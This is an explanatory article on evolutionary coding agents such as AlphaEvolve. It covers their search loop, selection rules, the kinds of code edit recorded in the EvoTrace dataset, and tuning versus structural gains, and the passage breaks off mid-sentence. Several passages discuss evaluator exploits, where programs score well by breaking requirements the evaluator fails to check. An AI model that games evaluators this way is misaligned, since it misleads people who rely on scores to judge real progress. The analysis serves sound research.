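# Evolutionary coding agents: what they change in code, and whether their gains serve the intended objective

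## What is an evolutionary coding agent, and what does its score measure?

An evolutionary coding agent is a system that uses a large language model to modify computer programs, runs and scores each modified version automatically, and selects which versions to modify next. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Researchers have used such agents to look for mathematical constructions, write scheduling rules for computer systems, speed up the low-level code that runs on graphics processors, and solve programming-contest problems. In each of these areas, a person can write an evaluator, which is a program that runs each modified version, checks that it is valid, and returns a number called the score. The agent searches for the version with the highest score.

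The intended objective is what the people who write an evaluator want from the winning program, such as a faster schedule or a more efficient way to move data. The score approximates this objective, sometimes very closely and sometimes not. A rising score also doesn't show what happened inside the search to produce it.

### One turn of the loop

A user starts by supplying a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (typically a naive one) and an evaluation, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve. The starting program should already work. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as unsuitable for turning a plain description into code.

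From there the system repeats a cycle, which Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, set out formally. Let D be the database of every candidate so far, where each entry holds a program x, its score s and any artifacts a, such as logs or error messages. A search strategy picks three things to put in the next prompt: a parent program p from D, a variation operator π (an instruction about what kind of change to make) and, optionally, a set I of other programs from D as inspiration. The language model G then writes a child,

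x′ ~ G( · | p, π, I ),

the evaluator returns the pair (s′, a′), and the system adds (x′, s′, a′) to D. It then selects again. When the budget runs out, the result is the highest-scoring program in D.

The prompt is mostly code. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) includes its prompt template, which contains the parent program, its performance metrics, any text feedback from the evaluator and instructions for the change. The model can reply in three ways. In a diff edit, it quotes a passage of the parent and supplies a replacement. In a full rewrite, it returns the whole program. In a crossover, it combines the parent with a second program from the archive. Markers in the file show which lines the model may change, and ShinkaEvolve discards any reply that changes other lines and requests a new one.

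Each candidate this cycle produces counts as one proposal, even if it took several model calls. A candidate's lineage is the chain of parents from it back to the starting program. An independent run is one complete search from the starting program, and many studies allow 100 or 200 proposals per run.

The archive of programs persists from one turn to the next. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so only the text it receives changes between proposals. That text tends to get longer because an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during a run, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Independent sampling, the simplest alternative, gives the model only the task description each time and keeps the best of many separate programs.

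A few systems train the model during the run. Liu and colleagues list SOAR, which alternates between search and fine-tuning, and ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and FLEX, which use reinforcement learning. In these systems, a gain late in the run may come from changes to the model as well as from a better archive.

### Origins and selection rules

Genetic programming, which John Koza and others developed in the early 1990s, used the same loop without a language model. It made random changes to the syntax of programs in a population and kept the fittest. Most random changes break a program, whereas a language model's edits are usually syntactically valid and often have a recognisable purpose, which makes a search of a few hundred or a few thousand candidates worthwhile.

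DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model in this role and found new mathematical constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares it with its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, allows evaluations that last for hours, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes using the fast Gemini Flash for breadth and the more powerful Gemini Pro for depth. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers that December, and it became generally available in July 2026.

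AlphaEvolve's own code is closed, so most outside research relies on open frameworks. They share the loop and differ mainly in how they choose parents. Always editing the current best program is the obvious rule, but a search that follows it easily gets stuck on a program that no small edit improves. Each framework has its own remedy:

- AlphaEvolve combines two older ideas, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, explain. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each of many different kinds instead of a single overall winner. Islands are subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.
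- OpenEvolve, Asankhaya Sharma's open-source version of AlphaEvolve (2025), follows the same design. By default it devotes 30% of its choices to exploration and 70% to refining strong programs.
- ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, can rank programs by score and pick the one at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). With α = 0 every program has an equal chance, and with a very large α the best one nearly always wins. An alternative rule multiplies a score term by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children a program already has, so that neglected programs get a turn.
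- GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built to improve prompts and also tried on code, looks at individual test cases. It finds the candidates that do best on each case, removes any that another candidate dominates, and favours those that lead on the most cases. A program with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it alone handles a difficult case. Before each edit the model also reflects in writing on what went wrong.
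- EvoX treats the selection rule as something to evolve. When the score stalls, a language model writes a new rule, drawing on a record of how earlier rules performed.
- AdaEvolve, by Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), varies the share of exploration between 10% and 70%, raising it as recent improvements dry up. It also moves effort towards the islands that are improving. If they all stall, a separate model call proposes a different approach.

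### The recurring tasks

The same few problems recur in this research. The most common is circle packing, in which the agent must fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii.

A candidate program outputs the centres and radii of 26 circles. For a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r, the evaluator checks that x and y both lie between r and 1 − r, which keeps the circle inside the unit square. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, it also checks that the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. The evaluator rejects the candidate if any check fails; otherwise, the score is the sum of all the radii. The best human result in the comparison by Cemri and colleagues is 2.634, AlphaEvolve reached 2.635, and several open frameworks have reached 2.636, so these results differ only from the third decimal place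 onward.

In the Heilbronn triangle problem, the program places 11 points in a triangle of area 1, and the score is the area of the smallest triangle that any three of the points form. The points form 165 triangles, and moving one point changes 45 of them, so a move that enlarges the smallest triangle can easily shrink another. The best human arrangement scores about 0.036.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs heuristic contests on optimisation problems whose exact optimum is impractical to find, so entrants compete for the best score. ALE-Bench turns these contests into a benchmark, and its Lite version contains ten of them. Candidates in EvoTrace, a collection of search records used in later sections, are C++ programs. The contests include private cases that serve as a held-out test. Lange and colleagues used the score on the public cases to guide the search, then submitted the best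 program to the private cases.

Three further tasks come from computer systems research. Cheng and colleagues took most of their problems from published papers and used simulators as evaluators, since running a real database or cloud network thousands of times would be slow. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, give the scoring rules for the versions that recur:

- PRISM assigns language models to graphics processors. The score is a success rate plus the reciprocal of the worst memory pressure on any processor, so spreading the load well raises it.
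- Cloudcast plans how to copy data to several destinations across cloud providers. The score rises as the transfer bill falls.
- Transaction scheduling orders a batch of database transactions, some of which touch the same data and have to wait for one another. The time to finish the batch is the makespan, and the score is 10⁶ / (1 + makespan). A makespan of 227 time units gives a score of about 4,386.

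### Score, intended objective and capability

In circle packing, the score and the intended objective are almost the same. If all the inequalities hold, the packing is valid, regardless of the code that produced it.

In the systems tasks, the score can differ more from the intended objective. Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit this kind of search because correctness is relatively easy to verify, for example by confirming that a load balancer schedules every task it receives. Yet Oved and colleagues found that the transaction-scheduling evaluator never confirms that a schedule includes every transaction. Somebody still has to think of writing even an easy check, and working out what to check seems to be a large part of the work in practice. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would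 steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

A simulator's score can also differ from performance on the real system. The transaction simulator that Cheng and colleagues used assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. A complete, valid schedule with an excellent score is therefore excellent for that simplified database, but its benefit on a real database has to be measured separately.

The third concept is capability, which is what a program, a framework or a model can do beyond the cases the evaluator scored. A circle-packing score of 2.636 shows that a particular packing exists. A program that runs a good optimiser can earn the same score as one that prints 26 stored circles, but only the optimiser might work for 27 circles. Georgiev and colleagues address this by running AlphaEvolve in two modes. In generalizer mode, the evaluator runs each program on a range of problem sizes,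 so the score gives some evidence of whether the method works in general.

In their search mode, each candidate is a search procedure that has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and it may start from the best one found so far. This is an efficient way to find good constructions, but a late candidate can score well largely because it started from a good one, and the same code might do poorly from scratch.

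A single score is also weak evidence about a framework, because how frameworks rank can depend on how many times each is run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran three frameworks 40 times each on every task with the model gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last on the expected score of one run and first on the expected best score of forty. Its score rose from 1.19 thousandths for one run to 1.82 for the best of forty, while OpenEvolve's rose from 1.33 to 1.52.

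A run with fixed weights does not change the language model's capability. The score reflects the result that model reached with a given evaluator, starting program and amount of computation.

### Explanations for a higher score

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, who assembled EvoTrace from 121 runs of four frameworks, observe that the same best score can come from quite different mechanisms. Together with the problems that other groups have reported, their list gives these candidates:

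- The search found new program structure, meaning an algorithm that works differently from the one in the parent.
- It tuned numeric constants, such as a step size or a number of restarts, and left the algorithm alone.
- The model supplied an idea it already knew. Cheng and colleagues suspect this in one version of transaction scheduling, where OpenEvolve began with random ordering and arrived at the best published algorithm, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.
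- The search used more computation than the method it was compared with, whether as extra model tokens, extra proposals or longer running time inside the evaluator.
- Selection picked out a lucky result. The transaction-scheduling evaluator draws a random workload for each evaluation, so the top score among thousands is partly the top draw. Oved and colleagues re-evaluated each run's best program for this reason.
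- The program overfitted: it improved on the cases that the search scored, and the improvement does not carry over to unseen ones.
- The program is an evaluator exploit, which scores well by breaking a requirement that the evaluator fails to check.

Several of these can contribute to one curve. Cemri and colleagues describe a circle-packing run of AdaEvolve with GPT-5 that began at a score of 0.9598. The first proposal reached 2.4390, 88% of the total rise. The score climbed to 2.5414 by the seventh iteration and then stalled until the fifteenth, when the separate model call suggested SLSQP, a constrained optimiser. The next proposal scored 2.6095. SLSQP was new to that lineage, but it is a standard routine in the Python library SciPy. The jump therefore combined a structural change with an idea very likely already present in the model. Small refinements then brought the score to 2.636 by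 iteration 65. They make up less than 2% of the total rise and include the whole margin over the human record.

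## What do these systems change in the code, and which changes raise the score?

In the AdaEvolve run on circle packing, one lineage combined a borrowed optimiser with a long series of small refinements. One run can't show whether that mixture is typical. Pelleriti and colleagues compared parents with their children across all of EvoTrace, sorted the differences into nine kinds of edit, and counted how often a higher score followed each kind.

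### The EvoTrace collection

EvoTrace contains 121 independent runs of 100 iterations each. OpenEvolve produced 44 of them, EvoX 30, GEPA 29 and ShinkaEvolve 18. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, and the other ten are the ALE-Bench Lite contests. The paper reports 65 maths runs and 56 contest runs in one place, but 59 and 62 in another.

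Five language models wrote the programs. The main one was deepseek-reasoner, and the others were claude-sonnet-4-6, claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-3-flash-preview and deepseek-chat, which has no reasoning step. All five are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer systems.

Together, the runs produced 10,672 distinct programs from 18,400 model calls. A typical run made about 100 programs and used 1.7 million prompt tokens and 535,000 output tokens. EvoTrace stores each program's full source, its parent, the prompt that produced it and the evaluator's output, which gives 10,479 parent–child pairs that anyone can compare line by line.

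Very few of these edits led to the winning program. The median maths run had six edits between the starting program and the final best one, and the median contest run had four. The other ninety or so edits were on branches that died out. Some may still have helped, because a program on a dead branch can appear in a later prompt as inspiration.

### Nine kinds of edit

The first author, Nico Pelleriti, read samples of edits and proposed categories, which the co-authors merged and split until the list stopped changing. A language model, deepseek-chat, then assigned every edit to one or more of the nine categories.

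| Label | What the edit does | Example from EvoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tuning (the paper's "hyperparameter tuning") | Changes numbers or settings and leaves the algorithm alone | A new cooling rate |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role | A boundary bonus in a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different method | A derived formula in place of a scan over many graph sizes |
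| Composition | Adds a component and keeps the existing ones | A swap move in a plan search |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost | A partial sort in place of a full sort |
| Bug fix | Corrects a hidden defect | A check that a helper function succeeded |
| Pruning | Removes a phase or feature | Deletion of a final "shake" phase |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour | A type definition in a new position |
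| External dependency | Adds or removes an import or library | New imports of JAX and Optax, two numerical libraries |

Constant tuning is the simplest kind. Many of the Heilbronn programs use simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some harmful moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" falls. The cooling rate sets how quickly it falls. An edit can consist of this one change:

```python
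cooling_rate = 0.99992   # parent
cooling_rate = 0.99988   # child
```

An efficiency edit changes how the program computes something. In the contest problem ahc027, a program needed the dirtiest fifth of the cells on a grid. The parent sorted every cell. The child used a standard C++ function that moves the largest elements to the front without putting them in order (the names here are shortened):

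```cpp
std::sort(cells.begin(), cells.end());                  // parent
std::nth_element(cells.begin(), cells.begin() + k,      // child
                 cells.end(), dirtier_first);
```

The same child also cut a limit on attempts from 500 to 200, so it has the constant-tuning label too. Most edits (67.4%) have at least two labels. One Heilbronn edit deleted a whole phase of the search and also changed the number of restarts from 35 to 25, the steps per restart from 250,000 to 280,000, the starting temperature from 0.15 to 0.12, and the cooling rate in its fifth decimal place. The score rose by 0.067, but the record doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

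Architectural changes are easier to recognise. In one geometric task, the child replaced a 14-sided polygon with two concentric heptagons.

### Common edits and helpful edits

Constant tuning is the most common label in both the maths and the contest runs. Pelleriti and colleagues found that three rarer labels have better odds of a score rise. Their measure is the odds ratio. If a share p of the edits with a label raise the score, and a share q of the edits without it do, then

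odds ratio = [ p / (1 − p) ] / [ q / (1 − q) ].

The odds ratio for raising the score is 3.58 for external dependency (104 edits), 1.61 for efficiency (464 edits) and 1.55 for architectural change (1,075 edits). These ratios multiply the odds of success, not the probability. If 20% of other edits raised the score, for example, an odds ratio of 3.58 would correspond to a success rate of about 47%, and one of 1.55 to about 28%. The external-dependency figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 104 edits. Under the same 20% assumption, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2.4 to 5.3, and the range is wider still because edits from the same run aren't independent.

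The study's conclusion from these ratios is that most score gains come from a small set of edit types that the search rarely tries. The odds ratios don't establish this, because they measure how often an attempt succeeds and not how much of the total progress it supplies. The study also reports that, among edits that set a new best score for the run, efficiency is 1.49 times as common as among all edits, external dependency 1.34 times and constant tuning 1.32 times. If the labels cover all 10,479 edits, external dependency makes up about 1% of edits and therefore only about 1.3% of the new records, while efficiency makes up about 6.6% of the records. Constant tuning is the most common label overall and is also over-represented among the records, so it must be present in many more of them than either of the other two.

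The lineages of the final programs show much the same mix, with efficiency edits at 1.42 times their usual share, constant tuning at 1.27 times and composition at 1.21 times. Architectural change is not among the leading labels in either count, despite its good odds of beating the parent. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some rare edits succeed more often per attempt, while constant tuning appears in a large part of the score gains.

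Using libraries to make code faster is much more common in ordinary software work. *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?* (Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,254 code changes from 216 performance-related contributions by Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Changed names were the largest category, at 37%, and most of these came from Devin replacing a library with a faster one. These agents weren't doing evolutionary search, and the study selected contributions by their performance label without measuring a speed-up. But the result suggests that the low share in EvoTrace is due more to the tasks than to a tendency of language models to avoid importing libraries.

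### How far to trust the labels

Pelleriti checked the judge by labelling 200 edits without seeing its answers. Pelleriti and the judge gave exactly the same set of labels to 74.5% of the edits. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.77 over the nine labels. Kappa is (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

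Agreement of 0.77 is substantial by the usual standards, but the check was narrow. All 200 edits came from three runs, and the only human labeller was the person who first proposed the categories. A second labeller from outside the project would have shown whether other people draw the same boundaries between categories such as local refinement and composition.

The paper also reports that the judge failed on one label, external dependency, which has the highest odds ratio. Despite a promise of agreement figures for each label, the appendix gives only the overall ones, so the size of the problem is unknown. The failure is surprising because I would expect an import statement to be easy to spot.

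The labelled edits also may not cover all of EvoTrace. The text describes them as doing so, but a figure caption lists only two runs of "openevolve_native" among them, and the collection has 44 OpenEvolve runs. If most of those runs are missing, the rare labels make up a larger share of the edits than the calculation above assumes.

### What the odds ratios cannot separate

Even perfect labels would not show which change raised the score. The edit that introduced JAX and Optax also replaced the optimisation method, and it has both labels. A higher score after such an edit could come from the libraries, the new method or the two together.

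As a search goes on, it becomes harder to tell which ideas raise the score. *ExpEvolve* (2026) formalizes the problem: if two ideas are always present together or absent together in the programs tried so far, no analysis of the scores can tell which one matters. This happens when a search concentrates on its best programs, because the ideas those programs share stop varying. Separating the effects of two such ideas requires programs that have one but not the other.

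The same kind of edit can also help in one part of a program and hurt in another. *Organon* (2026), a paper on self-improving search agents, diagnoses individual runs on some of the same contest problems. On ahc027, six changes to how the program constructs a route clearly lowered the score and only one raised it, while almost every change to how the program improves an existing route helped. These are after-the-fact readings of single runs, but an average of 1.55 for architectural change could easily hide such differences.

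Imperfect attributions can still help the search. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes an agent that records which component each edit changed and how each metric moved, then shows this record to the model before later edits. On twelve datasets for ranking search results, the agent matched the strongest baseline's final quality after a median of one third of the budget. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) similarly instructs the model to increase or decrease a code feature that has correlated with good scores. The paper explicitly makes no claim that these correlations are causal.

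### Repairs that count as progress

Another difficulty is that the odds ratio counts any rise over the parent's score as an equal success, whether the child improves a good program or gets a broken one running again. Pelleriti and colleagues print one example for each of their nine labels, and four of these examples look like repairs.

The refactor example is the clearest. A refactor leaves behaviour unchanged by definition, so it shouldn't affect the score at all. Yet this one, from a ShinkaEvolve run on the contest problem ahc026, raised the score by 9,248. The edit moved a type definition above the first function that uses it. In simplified form:

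```cpp
// parent
SimulationResult run(State s);          // name not yet defined
struct SimulationResult { long long energy_cost; };

// child
struct SimulationResult { long long energy_cost; };
SimulationResult run(State s);
```

A C++ compiler rejects a type name used before its declaration, so the parent very probably failed to compile and the child gained its 9,248 points by compiling. The composition example, from a different framework (EvoX) on the same contest problem, added a new search move and gained 9,252 points. It's hard to see why the two edits would gain almost the same amount unless both brought a failed program back to an ordinary score.

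The efficiency example, the partial sort, has a recorded gain of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, or roughly 2⁶³. This is the limit of a signed 64-bit integer, which programmers often use as a stand-in for "no valid result". The faster sort may have mattered if the parent had run out of time, but the recorded gain does not measure how much the algorithm improved.

In the external-dependency example, the parent seems to have been an empty template, so almost any working program would have scored higher. The part printed in the paper contains a placeholder comment where the original program was to be pasted, and the child replaces it with more than a hundred lines of JAX code.

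Pelleriti and colleagues chose these examples because they were easy to read, so four out of nine isn't an estimate of how common repairs are, but it does make the odds ratios a doubtful guide to which ideas improve working programs. Repairs would also explain why external dependency does so well against the parent and much less well among new records, although the comparison is rough because the two ratios are on different scales. EvoTrace stores the validity of every program, so anyone with the dataset could test this by recalculating the odds using only parents that ran correctly.

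A useful edit can also fail to register as a gain. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of an agent repeatedly detected that an instruction listed only five merchants when the data had thirty. Finding the fix was not enough to keep it in the population. In one version, it survived because performance on the question the agent was working on at the time also improved.

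### Does the code get longer?

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) found that programs tended to grow as the model revised them, most clearly in LLaMEA with GPT-4o. The study converted each program into a syntax tree and measured features such as size and nesting depth. It covered two families of systems, LLaMEA and Evolution of Heuristics, mostly with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

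More complex programs scored better on two of their three problem types, black-box optimisation and bin packing, while simpler programs did better on the travelling salesperson problem. Length is therefore not evidence of either progress or bloat. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish programs that differ only in their constants, because the programs' trees are identical. It therefore misses changes to constants, the most common edit in EvoTrace.

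In EvoTrace, program growth depended on the type of task. The median maths program ended 1.33 times as long as its starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants, so each line had more numbers to tune. Contest programs stayed about the same on both measures. Their starting programs were already large, and the contest runs used about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens as the maths runs.

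Large programs may also be harder to redesign. In one ahc026 run in *Organon*, every big gain from a redesign came from a parent program of at most about 27 kilobytes. Ten redesigns of programs of 28 kilobytes or more gained nothing, and several scored much worse. This is a single run, and the larger programs may have gained less because they came late, when there was the least left to improve.

### Deleted lines that come back

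While reading the edits, Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that lineages often restored lines they had deleted earlier. They call this cycling and wrote a program to measure it. For each edit, the program counts how many added lines match a line that the same lineage removed earlier. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were such restorations. The share rose during 118 of 121 runs, and the median gap between deletion and return was five iterations.

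Their worked example comes from an OpenEvolve run on the Heilbronn triangle problem:

| Iteration | What happens |
|---|---|
| i | The program contains `cooling_rate = 0.99992` |
| i + 1 | The child deletes that line and uses 0.99988 |
| i + 5 | A later child restores the line with 0.99992 |
| i + 9 | Another child deletes it again |
| i + 14 | The line returns |

Over fourteen iterations, then, the line left the program twice and came back twice, each time with the same value.

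The paper defines the 30% figure in two ways. In the abstract and main text, restored lines are byte-identical to deleted ones. In an appendix, the rate combines exact matches, lines that match once numbers are ignored, and changes to comments or spacing. Under the second definition, a new cooling rate of 0.99990 would count as a return even if the lineage had never tried it. *EvoReplay*, the software Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues released with the study, provides both a raw count and a structural count that leaves out changes to numbers, so a user can separate them. Until someone publishes the rate for each category, 30% is best read as an upper limit on exact restoration.

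The rise during a run is also weak evidence that the model's habits change. The set of deleted lines can only grow, so a new line becomes more likely to match one even if those habits stay the same. Short lines that occur in nearly every program, such as a lone closing brace, may match by chance. A comparison with human programmers, or with randomly shuffled edit histories, would show how much of the 30% is unusual.

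Returning to an old line can be the right correction, such as restoring 0.99992 if 0.99988 turned out worse. Effort is wasted when the model retries the same failed alternative because its prompt doesn't include the earlier attempt. Across 26 runs, the median change in cycling just after a new best score was −0.021, with large moves in both directions. The authors had expected cycling to jump at that point, as the search made small changes to the code around the new best.

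Giving the model access to its history seems to help. In the production-system experiments in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, one version of the agent could look up earlier programs, their lineages and their scores. It trailed a version without this access for much of the search and made most of its gains in the last thirty iterations. The model had consulted the earlier records before two of those late improvements. A different version received a changing table of scores but couldn't open the programs behind them, so it couldn't tell what a high-scoring entry did.

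### Diffs favour tuning

The form in which the model replies has a large effect on what it changes. On one contest problem, ahc015, the researchers measured how many of the changed code lines were old lines with new numbers:

| Model and reply format | Share of changed lines that only retune numbers |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 44% |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 26% |
| deepseek-reasoner, diff edits | 20% |
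| deepseek-reasoner, full programs | 2% |

With the same model on the same task, the share fell from 20% to 2% when the model wrote out the whole program instead of a diff. The median across the collection was 8%, and the range was 2% to 44%.

The direction is plausible because the diff format encourages small changes, and some prompts include an explicit instruction to make them. The diff prompt in *LEVI* (2026), another evolutionary framework, requires "surgical" edits of at most 5 to 20 lines per block. Nobody has tested whether that wording causes the tuning.

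Part of the difference could arise because a model that rewrites a whole file changes many lines in passing, so the same number of retuned constants makes up a smaller share. The comparison also covers only one model on one problem. The paper's claim that reply format matters more than the choice of model rests on these four rows, yet the gap between Gemini Flash and deepseek-reasoner with diffs is 24 percentage points, larger than the 18 points between the two formats. A higher tuning share also doesn't mean a worse search, because constant tuning appears often among the new records.

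### Loss of variety without selection

Cycling in EvoTrace could come from the model, the selection rule or both. Repeatedly selecting similar parents would produce similar children with any model. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested a model without selection or scoring. The researchers asked it to change a small program, accepted any valid program it returned, then asked it to change that one, and continued for 300 steps.

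The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a tiny language with commands such as IF, WHILE and TURN_LEFT. For each program the researchers also recorded a skeleton, in which placeholders replace the specific actions, directions and tests. Swapping TURN_LEFT for TURN_RIGHT changes the program but not its skeleton, while adding a loop changes both.

The researchers ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps, and the median was about 10. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Classical random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a random new part, visited about 143 skeletons, so the small language evidently allowed far more variety than the model used.

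The prompt's wording greatly affected how many skeletons the chains visited. On average over 30 repetitions, they visited 1.7 with a prompt for "a small mutation" and 140, close to random mutation, with one for "exploratory modifications". Most wordings gave results nearer the low end. Prompts with similar meanings could give very different results, so a user can't easily predict whether a prompt will lead to few skeletons or many.

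Variety also depended on the model. In 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced as many as 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models that the researchers tested with and without it. They ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is tentative.

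This experiment shows that a language model can cycle without pressure from a score. It doesn't show how much of the cycling in EvoTrace has this cause. EvoTrace programs are in Python and C++, which models handle far better than an invented language, and an evolutionary prompt adds scores, error messages and other programs that may lead the model to produce something different. Variety also isn't valuable in itself, since most of what random mutation produces is useless.

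Work on ordinary code suggests the same thing, however. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models repeatedly asked to make code more readable restructured it at first, then changed it very little. They kept making changes indefinitely when prompts stressed renaming, while prompts that stressed comments helped the code stabilize.

Repetition also occurs in searches that have a score. In one batch of eight attempts on ahc027 in *Organon*, four independently made the same change, and all four lost. Some frameworks have started to counter this. Lange and colleagues had ShinkaEvolve reject new programs that were too similar to existing ones, using a numerical measure of code similarity and a language model as a second judge. On circle packing, this clearly outperformed accepting every program. *PACEvolve* (2026) also treats loss of variety as a failure mode and responds by returning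 the search to earlier states.

### Small improvements and novelty

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model improved on the best result so far strongly predicted how well an evolutionary search ended. It was about twice as good a predictor as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. How much a model's candidates differed from earlier ones did not predict the outcome. The study ran the same simple evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, twice each, and collected about 72,000 candidates.

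This first result is partly true by construction, since a run that improves more often will tend to finish higher. A second analysis compared each candidate with its own parents. Models that made larger changes finished lower on average (a standardised coefficient of −0.33), but the coefficient shrank to −0.02 once the researchers controlled for how often each model's candidates beat their parents. Large changes were apparently harmful because they beat their parents less often.

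The researchers then paired models that had similar ability on a task but different rates of improvement over the parent, and had the weaker improver write a growing share of the candidates. On a 60-city travelling salesperson problem and a bin-packing task, results got steadily worse as that share increased. On a prompt-writing task, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The researchers note that swapping models changes more than the rate of improvement.

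It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all old by 2026. Only the two bin-packing tasks involved evolving programs in the usual sense, while the candidates in the other tasks were city tours, written prompts or equations. But the pattern fits EvoTrace, where small numerical changes are common and appear more often than expected among the new records.

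It also fits the gains from rejecting near-copies. The loop that Zhang and colleagues used already removed duplicates before adding candidates to the population, so they measured novelty only among candidates that weren't duplicates. They found that unusual candidates raised the chance of a new best score when the population was concentrated in one region of the search space, but mostly didn't help when it was already scattered.

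## How much of a gain is a new algorithm, and how much is tuning?

Many of the edits that set new records in EvoTrace tune constants, usually alongside other changes. To measure how much tuning contributes on its own, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, froze their algorithms and tuned only their constants. In most of the cases they compared, this was enough to match the best program of the full run.

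### The tuning ceiling and the tuning gap

They treat a program p as a structure s with a list of numeric constants θ, written p = s(θ). In a simulated-annealing program for the Heilbronn problem, s is the annealing algorithm, and θ holds numbers such as the cooling rate and the number of restarts. If f is the evaluator's score, the tuning ceiling of a structure s₀ is the best score that any choice of constants can give it:

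ceiling(s₀) = max over θ of f( s₀(θ) ).

The tuning gap is the best score of the evolutionary run minus this ceiling:

gap(s₀) = f_evo − ceiling(s₀).

Suppose a run ends at 10 points. If tuning can raise an earlier program's score only to 7, the gap is 3, and the run needed a structural change to gain the last 3 points. If tuning can raise it to 10 or more, the gap is zero or negative, and the run could have reached its final score without any later structural change.

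The split between algorithm and tuning depends on which numbers count as constants. A circle-packing program that prints 26 stored circles contains 78 numbers, three for each circle. If all 78 belong to θ, the program's tuning ceiling is the best packing that exists, and every improvement counts as tuning. Real programs can mix stored answers with algorithms. On one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's programs often checked small cases one by one and then ran an optimisation. A ceiling is therefore meaningful only alongside a list of the constants the tuner could change.

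### Estimating the ceiling with 24 evaluations

EvoReplay estimates the ceiling with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test takes a lot of time or computing power. The method first tests a few random settings and fits a statistical model to their scores. The model predicts the score of any untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then tests a setting whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the actual score could be high, and updates the model with the result.

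The procedure has three steps. First, a single call to deepseek-reasoner picks up to eight constants and proposes a range for each. The prompt asks for numbers such as step sizes, cooling rates and restart counts, and rules out those that define the problem, such as the 26 in circle packing. Second, EvoReplay rewrites the program so that these constants sit in one block at the top. In simplified form:

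```python
PARAMS = {"cooling_rate": 0.99992, "num_restarts": 35}

cooling_rate = PARAMS["cooling_rate"]
num_restarts = PARAMS["num_restarts"]
```

Third, the optimiser tries 24 settings on the evaluator from the original run. The first 8 are random, and the statistical model guides the other 16.

The median program had six tunable constants, and 24 tests can't cover six dimensions well. Some of the ranges make this harder. For a cooling rate, the prompt specifies an evenly spaced range from 0.5 to 0.99999, but the Heilbronn programs printed in the paper use values above 0.9998, where only about one random draw in 2,600 would land. The best of the 24 scores is therefore a low estimate of the best score tuning could reach, and the true tuning gap may be smaller than the measured one.

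### The results and the Heilbronn case

Tuning raised the score of 22 of the 36 mid-run programs, left 8 unchanged and lowered 6. A program's true ceiling can't be lower than its original score, because the original constants are always one of the choices. In those six cases, the 24 tests probably missed settings as good as the original ones.

Pelleriti and colleagues then compared each of 15 tuned programs with the best program at the end of the run it came from. Thirteen matched or beat that program, with a median difference of +0.025. Pelleriti and colleagues don't explain why this comparison covers 15 programs instead of 36, and the median is hard to interpret because the tasks are scored on different scales.

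The largest gain came on the Heilbronn triangle problem, in a run whose label indicates deepseek-reasoner writing full programs. After 100 iterations, the run's best score was 0.521. Tuning an intermediate program from the same run gave 0.886, which is 1.70 times as high. The measured gap is

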